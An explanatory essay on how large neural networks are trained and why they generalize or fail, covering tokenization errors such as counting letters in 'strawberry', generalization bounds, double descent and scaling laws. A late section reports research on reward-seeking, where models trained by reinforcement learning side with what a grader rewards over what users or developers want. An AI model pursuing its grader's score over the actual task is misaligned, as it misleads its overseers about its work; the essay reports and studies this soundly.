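# Why Large Neural Networks Succeed and Fail in Ways That Are Hard to Explain

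## How large neural networks are made and what is not understood about them

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. It learns from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Most current speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation systems use neural networks, as do chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Engineers found the methods for training them largely by trial and error, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), and theory still plays little part in the daily work. The networks perform much better than the older theory of machine learning could guarantee or explain. They also fail in ways that their makers did not predict, sometimes on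 questions that a child can answer.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

The simulated neurons of a network are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum (replacing negative values with zero, for example) and passes the result to the next layer. These weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about 175 billion parameters.

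Before training, the parameters are random and so, in effect, is the output. To improve it, developers need a loss: a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. They then apply gradient descent, whose basic form fits on one line:

θ(next) = θ(now) − η ∇L(θ(now))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and ∇L for the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A toy network might have one parameter and the loss (θ − 3)². At θ = 5 the loss and the slope are both 4, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves to 4.6 and the loss falls to 2.56. Further steps bring θ closer to 3. In a real network, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates all the slopes by passing the error backwards through the layers. Training repeats the same operation on billions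 of parameters at once, without anyone deciding what a particular parameter should represent.

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The Yale Review gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the one that follows in the text, perhaps "deserved" or "expected". It does this by reducing a loss, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

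The text comes mostly from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) cites Dolma, a public training set of three trillion tokens, 85.3% of which came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. This stage doesn't teach the network to be helpful, or even to answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, where they give the model examples of good conversations, have people choose the best of several replies, or reward it for correct solutions. Each method adjusts the parameters again. Developers increasingly look to post-training for new gains, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review.

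When somebody uses the trained model, its parameters normally stay fixed. The program computes a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text as input. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers. Researchers who want repeatable results often set the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token. Many recent models also write a long stretch of intermediate working, or "thinking", before the answer, producing it token by token in the same way.

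### Tokens and the letters in "strawberry"

Tokens partly explain why language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a well-known failure. A vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which an algorithm selects by how often chunks of letters occur in text. Each token has an identifying number, which the network converts into an embedding, a list of values that training adjusts and that comes to reflect how people use the token. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry". A capital letter, or a space or bracket in front of the word, can change the division, and the 16 variants listed in the paper contain 22 different tokens. The network doesn't receive the letters within a token, so to count the r's it must have learned from its training text that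 "str" contains one and "berry" two.

In 2024 many models could not count the r's in "strawberry". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces an exchange from that August in which ChatGPT answered two and kept to that answer after the user had spelled out the word. Leading models now generally get this question right, but similar questions took longer. OpenAI's ChatGPT account announced success on "strawberry" on 28 April 2026. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026), a reporter tried the then current GPT-5.5, and it counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. A single trial proves little about how often the error occurs.

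A later case shows how easily such anecdotes mislead. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from September in which ChatGPT's voice mode repeatedly counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four, and named GPT-6 as its underlying model. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question on to a stronger one. The video is therefore evidence about a product people were using, but not about GPT-6.

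Systematic tests of letters and characters provide more detail, though mostly for smaller models. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 2 to 32 billion parameters each. Three models of one family scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8%, from smallest to largest, when asked for the number of characters in a string. The best of all eight models succeeded 6.75% of the time when asked to copy out the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words. Size evidently helps with short words, but the skill does not carry over to long documents.

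Tokenization may explain part of this. Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. Most of the 197 comparisons showed no significant difference, but in 23 of the 25 that did, the random strings were easier, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity were the problem. The likely reason is that tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English, so each token hides fewer letters.

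Rabe and colleagues altered the network itself. They trained pairs of small models on the same data in the same order, and in one model of each pair they added spelling information to the embedding of every token. In the largest pair, with about 900 million parameters per model, this raised accuracy at counting a given letter from 12.6% to 27.4%. Since the added spelling was the only deliberate difference, its absence must account for some of the errors, but it cannot account for all of them, because the improved model still got nearly three in four questions wrong and neither model could spell a single test word backwards. *CharBench* (2025) also suggests other causes, since it found that counting accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, doubts the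 token explanation because "strawberry" is a common word and its tokens must be familiar. But writers rarely spell out common words, so a model could see "strawberry" often without learning its letters. Tokens are best regarded as one cause among several.

The newest test of leading models, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Google DeepMind, covers easy questions in general. It put 544 elementary prompts to 18 models, in groups of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted as passed only if the answers were right on every repeat and every variant. Vision questions accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model of mid-2026 got wrong, so the error rates will overstate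 how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong. The best models' remaining failures are mostly due to inconsistency, since with four attempts at each question they got at least one right answer in every group.

### Three meanings of understanding

People who say that nobody understands these systems may mean any of three things. They may mean that nobody can predict a model's average error, such as its loss on text outside its training data. They may mean that nobody can predict whether the model will succeed at a given task, such as counting the r's in "cranberry". Or they may mean that nobody knows the internal mechanism behind an answer, such as which computation in which parts of the network produced the wrong answer "two".

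Being able to predict a model's average error does not mean being able to predict how it will do on a particular task, and neither requires knowing how the model works. A scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's average error from its size, data and computation, can be accurate and still not help predict how the model will answer a question about the spelling of "cranberry", because such questions make up so little of the text that they hardly affect the average. A correct forecast about a task doesn't reveal the mechanism either. The Yale Review describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It had partly learned to detect rulers, which were common in the training photographs of malignant lesions but not in those of benign ones, so a ruler in the picture made it more likely to classify the lesion as malignant. A correct forecast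 of its accuracy on similar photographs would have given no warning of trouble in a clinic that did not use rulers. Knowing part of the mechanism can also leave a model's answers unpredictable. Engineers know exactly how a tokenizer divides "cranberry", but they still have to run the model to find out what it will answer.

Different researchers pursue these aims. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, of training and its aggregate results. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter a trained network's weights and its activations (the numbers that neurons pass to one another) to learn what the network computes internally.

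### Complexity and secrecy

According to Simon and colleagues, four ingredients define a deep learning system: the architecture (the arrangement of layers), the data, the task as expressed in the loss, and the learning rule, which is essentially the line of algebra above with its starting values and settings. Whoever trains a network can inspect all four and record every weight, activation and gradient at every step. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. Engineers also wrote the governing equations themselves, whereas astronomers and biologists must infer theirs from observation. Few sciences have such access to what they study.

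On this account, large neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex. Changing one parameter alters the effect of many others, and the outcome of training depends in subtle ways on settings such as the learning rate. The training data is hard to describe simply, even when every document is available to read. Reading out the parameters of GPT-3 at one per second would take more than five thousand years, and the list would not explain any of the model's answers.

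Secrecy is a separate problem. Barolo distinguishes three kinds of model. Makers of proprietary models disclose little about them. Open-weight models come with their parameters but usually without their data. The few fully open models, such as the OLMo 2 family, also come with their data, code and training records. Outsiders who study a commercial chatbot lack most of what Simon and colleagues describe. Full disclosure would help them a great deal, but it would not settle the main questions, because the companies' own engineers already have all of this material and still proceed largely by trial and error.

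### Three kinds of odd behaviour

Three patterns of behaviour recur throughout the research on these systems.

An attractor is a state or cycle that a repeated process tends toward from many starting points. For example, a model might rewrite a story, then rewrite the new version, and so on. If stories about different things all end up as the same few stock sentences, those sentences are an attractor.

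A model is called jagged when its strengths and weaknesses are much more uneven than a person's. For example, a model that can prove a difficult theorem but misreads the time on a clock is jagged, because a person who could prove the theorem could almost certainly read the clock.

Format sensitivity is a large drop in a model's performance when the layout or wording of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. For example, a model might answer a multiple-choice question correctly when the options are labeled A to D but incorrectly when they are labeled 1 to 4.

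### What each kind of evidence can support

Evidence about such behaviour comes from different kinds of sources, and the strength of a conclusion depends on the source. A mathematical proof shows what must happen whenever its assumptions hold, but the assumptions are usually restrictive. Theorists work with networks that lack the nonlinear step, or whose layers are infinitely wide, to make the mathematics tractable. A proof about such a network can explain how an effect is possible, but researchers have to take measurements to find out whether the same effect operates in a chatbot.

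Researchers can learn about causes from small training runs by changing one ingredient and holding the others fixed, as Rabe and colleagues did with spelling. But they cannot be sure that the result holds at a larger scale. Rabe and colleagues trained models across a roughly twentyfold range of sizes and found a fairly steady benefit, equivalent to about 8% more computation. That is encouraging, but GPT-3 was almost two hundred times larger than their largest model.

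Tests of commercial models examine the systems people actually use, which small experiments cannot do, but the investigator controls only the question. The company may have changed the model since last week or, as in the voice-mode case, may be running a different model than the user thinks. The training data may also have included the test. The Yale Review notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that its training data included the earlier problems. These tests can show that a system fails, and how often under stated conditions. To find out why, researchers generally need a model whose internals they can inspect or that they can retrain.

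## Mathematical theories of why oversized networks generalize

Generalization means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. Classical learning theory ties it to how many functions a program could have learned. If a program can produce only a few functions and one of them fits the training examples, that function probably captures a real pattern. But a program that can produce enough functions will have one that fits any set of examples, including their accidents and errors, so a good fit proves little. Neural networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly. The classical reasoning implies that they should generalize badly, but they generalize well, and theorists disagree about why.

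### A classical bound on test error

Suppose that training selects one classifier, h, from a list of N candidates, using n labelled examples that come at random from some source. The list must exist before anyone sees the examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

R(h) is the test error, the share of new examples from the same source that h gets wrong. R̂(h) is the training error, the share of the n training examples that h gets wrong. δ is the risk that the sample is so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. The square root is the complexity term, which grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the number of examples increases. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the term is 0.022, so with at least 95% probability the test error will be no more than 2.2 percentage points above the training error.

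For a neural network, the candidates are all possible settings of its parameters. A network with 1,649,402 parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 52,780,864 settings. With 50,000 training images, the complexity term is about 19, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 1,900%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Few of them took this count as the last word, since training might only ever reach a small and simple part of the list. They therefore looked for measures of what a set of classifiers can actually do. One is Rademacher complexity, ℜ, and for problems with two classes it gives the bound

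R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ℜ + 3√[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

To calculate ℜ, we label each training example +1 or −1 by coin toss and find the candidate that matches the most labels. It scores 1 if it matches every label and 0 if it matches only half. ℜ is the average of this best score over all possible tosses. If the candidates cannot fit random labels, ℜ is close to 0 and the bound is useful.

### Networks that fit random labels

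Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks can fit noise. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, and replaced all the training labels with random ones. They trained several standard networks on these labels with the same settings they had used for the original ones. Nothing in a picture predicted its random label, so a network could fit the labels only by memorizing them. The table gives the results for networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

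| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

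Guessing gives 10% accuracy on ten classes, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that carried over to new pictures. Memorizing the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones, and the networks could even fit pictures made of pure random noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

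These results also make the second bound uninformative. If a set of networks can match every possible labelling of the training examples, the best score is 1 for every series of coin tosses, so ℜ = 1. The bound then allows the test error to exceed the training error by up to 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. ℜ is calculated for the whole set, which includes both the network trained on correct labels and the one that memorized random labels, so both get the same useless guarantee. Zhang and colleagues could not test every labelling, but a network that fits random labels so easily can presumably fit nearly all labellings.

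The argument applies not just to Rademacher complexity but to any complexity term that depends on the network and the training method but not on the labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points, so a valid term must be at least that large. The term is the same for the true labels, even though the small Inception network's actual gap was only about 14 points. This also rules out uniform stability as an explanation for the small gap, because uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one training example is replaced, does not depend on the labels either.

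Most of the small Inception network's generalization did not depend on regularization, which had been an obvious explanation before the experiment. Engineers use regularization to discourage memorization, for example by penalizing large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that these two methods together raised the network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a network trained with regularization still memorized about 90% of the random labels. AlexNet was an exception, since it failed to fit random labels when large weights were penalized.

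*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though its model class is not simple. The experiment does not rule out a different kind of explanation, based on the particular function that training found and the labels used in training. Most later theories are of this kind.

### Double descent

Classical theory also predicts that as a model gets more parameters, its test error should fall while the model captures more of the pattern, then rise as it begins to fit noise. In many experiments the error does rise, but it peaks at about the size where the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. In 2019 Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named this curve double descent.

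Even in linear regression, adding a feature can reduce the harm from fitting a noisy example. Suppose the only training example has a target that should be 0 but was recorded as 1 because of a measurement error. If the model has one feature (one input number), with the value 0.1, then its coefficient w must satisfy 0.1w = 1, so w = 10. If the model also has a second feature, with the value 1, infinitely many pairs of coefficients satisfy 0.1w₁ + w₂ = 1. Minimum-norm regression chooses the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.10 and 0.99. A change of one unit in the first feature now moves the prediction by about 0.1 instead of 10. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same solution, even without a penalty on large coefficients.

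In a fuller example there are 100 training examples and 200 independent, normally distributed features. The features together account for a variance of 1 in the target, and noise adds 0.1. Ten strong features carry 40% of the signal, 190 weak ones share the rest, and the model receives the strong ones first. Belkin, Hsu and Xu derived the expected squared error for such cases in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*. Let p be the number of features in use, b² the variance they account for, and s² the remaining variance, including noise. Then

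for p up to 98: error = s² × 99 / (99 − p)

for p from 102: error = b² × (1 − 100/p) + s² × (p − 1) / (p − 101)

| Features used | Expected squared test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 1.16 |
| 90 | 4.92 |
| 98 | 41.8 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite |
| 110 | 4.72 |
| 150 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 0.70 |

With 100 features, the model can fit the 100 examples, noise included, in exactly one way, which usually requires very large coefficients. With more features, many sets of coefficients fit the examples, and the smallest of these cause less and less error as the number of features grows. The largest model predicts best, even though it fits every training example perfectly. But size alone does not help. With 200 additional features unrelated to the target, the formula gives an error of 0.88, because the model spreads its coefficients over useless inputs.

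Deep networks can behave in the same way. In *Deep Double Descent*, also from 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 after corrupting 15% of the labels. As width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak near the smallest width that could fit the training set, and fell again. They found a similar curve over a single long training run. More data can also hurt. Translation models of certain sizes did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak to their size. The peak is clearest when many labels are wrong, and stopping training early mostly removes it, so engineers who tune their models well may never see it.

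Double descent makes the random-label results less surprising. A model can fit all its data, including the noise, and still predict well if something selects a harmless solution from the many that fit. In linear regression, gradient descent selects the solution with the smallest coefficients, but theorists disagree about what selects the solution in deep networks.

### Gradient descent or the shape of parameter space

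One candidate is gradient descent itself. Theorists can solve its course exactly in deep linear networks, which have several layers but lack the nonlinear step. In the smallest case the network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct multiplier is s. If a and b start out equal, their product u changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is small, then fast, until u levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, u reaches half its final value after about 0.46 units of time if s is 10 and 3.45 if s is 1. A network with many inputs and outputs learns many such components at the same time and finishes learning the strong ones first. If the strong components are mostly pattern and the weak ones mostly noise, training captures the pattern before the noise. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary nonlinear networks also learned simple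 functions before complicated ones.

"Simple" needs a better definition than the obvious one, small coefficients, because these are not a reliable sign of good generalization even in linear models. Zhang and colleagues compared two linear models of handwritten digits, one trained on images first passed through a standard filter. The model with the filter had larger coefficients but about half the test error.

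The other candidate is the space of parameters. A network that has learned a simple rule uses only a few of its parameters, so the others can take almost any value without changing the output. A network that has memorized thousands of exceptions works only if nearly every parameter has the right value. Simple functions should therefore fill far more of the space than complicated ones, and almost any search that finds parameters fitting the data should find a simple function.

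In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing all the weights of a small network at random until the network classified every training image correctly. The resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. The method works only for tiny training sets. If each draw labelled the images in two classes as randomly as coin tosses, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 draws, and fitting 50 would take about a million billion.

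In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein ran a similar experiment with more mixed results. They compared networks found by random search with networks trained by gradient descent, varying width and depth and again using small samples. Wider networks generalized better only when trained by gradient descent, so the benefit of width came from the training method. Deeper networks generalized worse under both methods, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. Some generalization evidently doesn't require gradient descent, but gradient descent accounts for part of the advantage of size, which most needs explaining. Random search is infeasible on networks as large as those behind chatbots, so this kind of experiment can't settle the question for them.

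### Compression bounds and Wilson's argument

It is possible to prove a guarantee without deciding how training selects its solution. The counting bound treated all N candidates alike. Suppose instead that we fix a code for describing functions before seeing the data, and that the trained function h has a description of K bits. The bound then becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The size of the network no longer appears in the bound. If a network fits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and someone can compress it to 5,000 bits, its test error is at most about 19 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorized random labels gets no such guarantee, because it must contain the labels. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the complexity term larger than 1. Unlike the older bounds, this one therefore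 has different values for the two networks.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this idea by replacing the single function with a distribution over parameter settings around the trained one, and K with a measure of how far this distribution is from one chosen before training. If many nearby settings work equally well, the distribution can be wide, which keeps this distance small. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used such a bound on a network of about 470,000 parameters that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The bound guaranteed an error of at most about 16%, and the actual error was about 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound exceeded 100%. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues later obtained informative bounds for language models with nearly a billion parameters and found that the larger models were more compressible.

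These guarantees set error bounds much higher than the real error rates, and they often apply to a compressed or deliberately noisy version of the network rather than the one people would use. They also take compressibility as a measured fact. Simon and colleagues object that this leaves unexplained how the architecture and the training process make the network compressible.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, thinks the mystery was overstated from the start. In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that harmless overfitting, double descent and the success of oversized models are not unique to neural networks. One of his examples is a 150th-order polynomial with larger penalties on higher-order terms. It fits simple data with a simple curve and complicated data with a complicated one, and it can fit pure noise exactly.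 He also shows that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, can fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalize reasonably. He attributes these results to a "soft inductive bias", meaning that the model allows every solution but is biased toward simple ones that agree with the data. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds already describe such a bias, so he thinks the old theory was adequate and people had been using the wrong part of it.

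Wilson argues persuasively that the random-label result rules out only generalization bounds that ignore a model's bias toward simple functions. But the polynomial's bias comes from a penalty that a person wrote, and a deep network trained without regularization has no such penalty. Simon and colleagues accept that such a bias captures something important, and regard how networks implement it as the open question. Wilson does consider deep learning unusual in some respects. It learns its own representation of the data, it works on a very wide range of problems, and low-loss paths through parameter space often connect solutions from separate training runs.

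### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists often study layers with infinitely many neurons to see how a preference arises during training. This lets them calculate the behaviour of the whole layer without tracking each neuron, much as physicists do with the molecules in a gas. The result depends on how strongly they scale down the last layer's weights as the number of neurons grows.

If the weights shrink with the square root of the width, each one barely moves during training. Take a layer of 10,000 neurons. Each neuron's weights might change by about 0.01, and its contribution to the output carries a factor of 0.01, but 10,000 contributions of 0.0001 add up to 1. The output can change a great deal while every part of the network stays almost where it started. In that case a straight-line approximation describes the network throughout training:

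f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f(x; θ) is the output for the input x, θ₀ are the random starting parameters, and ∇f contains the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. Because the formula is linear in θ, training becomes a form of linear regression, which theorists can solve. The slopes at θ₀ stay fixed during training and define the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. Using the kernel and some statistics of the data, theorists can accurately predict the average test error of such a network, and the solution reproduces double descent.

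Such networks do not learn features, which is what most distinguishes deep learning. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a neuron or group of neurons responds to, such as an edge in a picture. In the straight-line approximation, the features stay as random as they were at the start, and training only changes how the network combines them. Theorists call this the lazy regime. The approximation overestimates how many examples real networks need.

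If the last layer's weights shrink in proportion to the width instead of its square root, the inner weights have to move much further to produce the same output, and the network learns features. This is called the rich regime. Chizat and colleagues showed the contrast in a small experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce. A student network with 200 neurons learned to imitate a teacher network with three, on inputs of two numbers each. When the researchers multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. One therefore cannot tell from a low loss whether a network has found the structure of the problem.

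Rich networks are much harder to analyse. Theorists have solved particular cases, usually with artificial data, but they have no general framework and do not agree on what a feature is. Many assume that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. Someone could refute it by showing that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

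### Learning mechanics and its critics

Solvable cases and infinite limits are two of the five lines of evidence that Simon and colleagues offer for learning mechanics, their proposed mathematical theory of training. Another is simple empirical laws. Scaling laws are the best known, but the edge of stability is a better example of a law that theory has partly explained. On the toy loss (θ − 3)², whose curvature is 2, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 2η. When η is 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth at every step. When η is 1.1, the factor is −1.2, so θ jumps back and forth across 3 and gets further away each time. In general, the steps diverge once the curvature exceeds 2/η. When researchers trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set at each step, the greatest curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered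 there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising (the oscillations push the parameters toward flatter regions), but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

The theory of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, has had the most practical success. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so a value found on a small model is too high for a large one. An analysis of infinitely wide networks led to a set of scaling rules, the maximal update parameterization, under which the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one that takes much more computation to train. The proof covers only infinitely wide networks, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

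The remaining line of evidence is that different systems often end up alike. Image generators with quite different architectures produced nearly identical pictures when researchers gave them the same random noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also seem to grow more similar as the models improve, though recent work shows that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity. No learning method can succeed on completely arbitrary data, so all these networks must be exploiting some structure that natural images, sounds and texts share, though nobody has a satisfactory description of it.

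Simon and colleagues use this evidence to answer familiar doubts about theory. They argue that networks are not too complicated for theory, because averages over many parameters and examples follow simple laws even where the details do not. In reply to the objection that practice does not need theory, they cite the transfer of hyperparameters and the example of steam engines, which existed before thermodynamics but benefited from it. They also deny that a theory has to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be of little use.

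Some AI-safety researchers object that learning mechanics has given up classical theory's aim of explaining why networks generalize and settled for describing whatever regularities it finds. They think the field understands less about deep learning than physicists understood about the sun before the Second World War. Those physicists knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, whereas deep learning theorists have some statistical regularities and only rudimentary ideas about how training produces capable systems. These critics think that proponents of a new theory should be able to name the insight earlier theories lacked. Defenders answer that a young science explains only small fragments until enough of them fit together, and some critics have grown more hopeful after studying the work on the rich regime.

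The critics are right that no one can yet calculate the exponents of scaling laws in advance for realistic data and architectures, even though scaling laws are the regularities the field knows best. But the theory has progressed since 2016, when its bounds were too loose to be informative. Researchers can now use it to set a large model's learning rate or predict where its curvature will settle.

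### Reinforcement learning and the spread of traits

Most of this theory concerns networks that learn from fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The data therefore changes as the model changes. Several groups have recently used mathematics from evolutionary biology to describe how a trait of the model, such as a tendency to agree with the user, changes during this training.

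Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give every answer a trait score s, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. T is the average score over all the answers that the model might give. One training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω, whose average is 1. If the scores of the answers themselves stay fixed, the change in the average is

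ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose that 20% of answers agree with the user and that a training step makes these 1.1 times as probable. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the share rises to 22%. This is the Price equation from biology, which describes how natural selection changes a trait's average. A trait can spread without causing success if it accompanies something that does, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

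They tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about which option was right, and earned a reward only for correct answers. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 training steps, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change. Following the hints is not a pure case of hitchhiking, though, because a weak model earns more reward by following hints that are mostly correct.

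The Price equation is an identity, so it must hold if the measurements are accurate. Researchers can calculate ω only after a training step, by comparing the new model with the old one. The equation can then attribute a change in behaviour to selection, but it cannot forecast the change before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at a forecast. Its formula for the push that a behaviour receives from one batch of training is

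push = κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is how far their average reward lies above that of the other answers to the same prompt, in standardized units, and κη is a constant fitted to a single training run. A behaviour in 1% of answers gets a fiftieth of the push that it would get in 50% of them. This combination predicted how behaviours changed during reinforcement learning better than their initial frequency alone.

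The same mathematics bears on reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever its grader will score highly instead of trying to do the task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that varied training encourages this. Training can strengthen a habit that helps with one kind of task only when that kind comes up, but it can strengthen the habit of working out what the grader will reward on any task. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at first. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, puts such arguments into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training methods. Like the toy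 model, it predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking.

The evidence on real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the results do not contradict each other, but reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce reward-seeking.

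### Averages and particular answers

Generalization bounds and learning mechanics both describe average behavior, so they can be accurate without predicting how a model will do on a particular task, such as spelling "cranberry". A bound also holds only for new cases from the same source as the training data. A question reworded in an unusual way, or a model's own output fed back to it, may come from a different source, in which case the bound no longer applies.

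The equations for reinforcement learning come closer to predicting particular behaviours, but researchers must first think of a trait and find a way to score it. Even then, they can predict only how often the trait will appear over many prompts, not the model's next answer. Developers cannot yet use any of these theories to predict which abilities the next model will have, or which rewording of a question will make it fail.

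## Training experiments on smooth progress, sudden abilities and unexpected gains

When developers cannot predict from theory what a model will do, they can train a series of smaller models, changing one thing at a time, and look for a pattern. Such experiments have produced the field's most reliable forecasts, which are of average loss. They have also found abilities that seem to appear without warning, and mathematics scores that improved after training with random rewards.

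### Scaling laws

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss per token on new text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Text is never fully predictable, so some loss would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The constant 1.69 estimates that remaining loss. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data.

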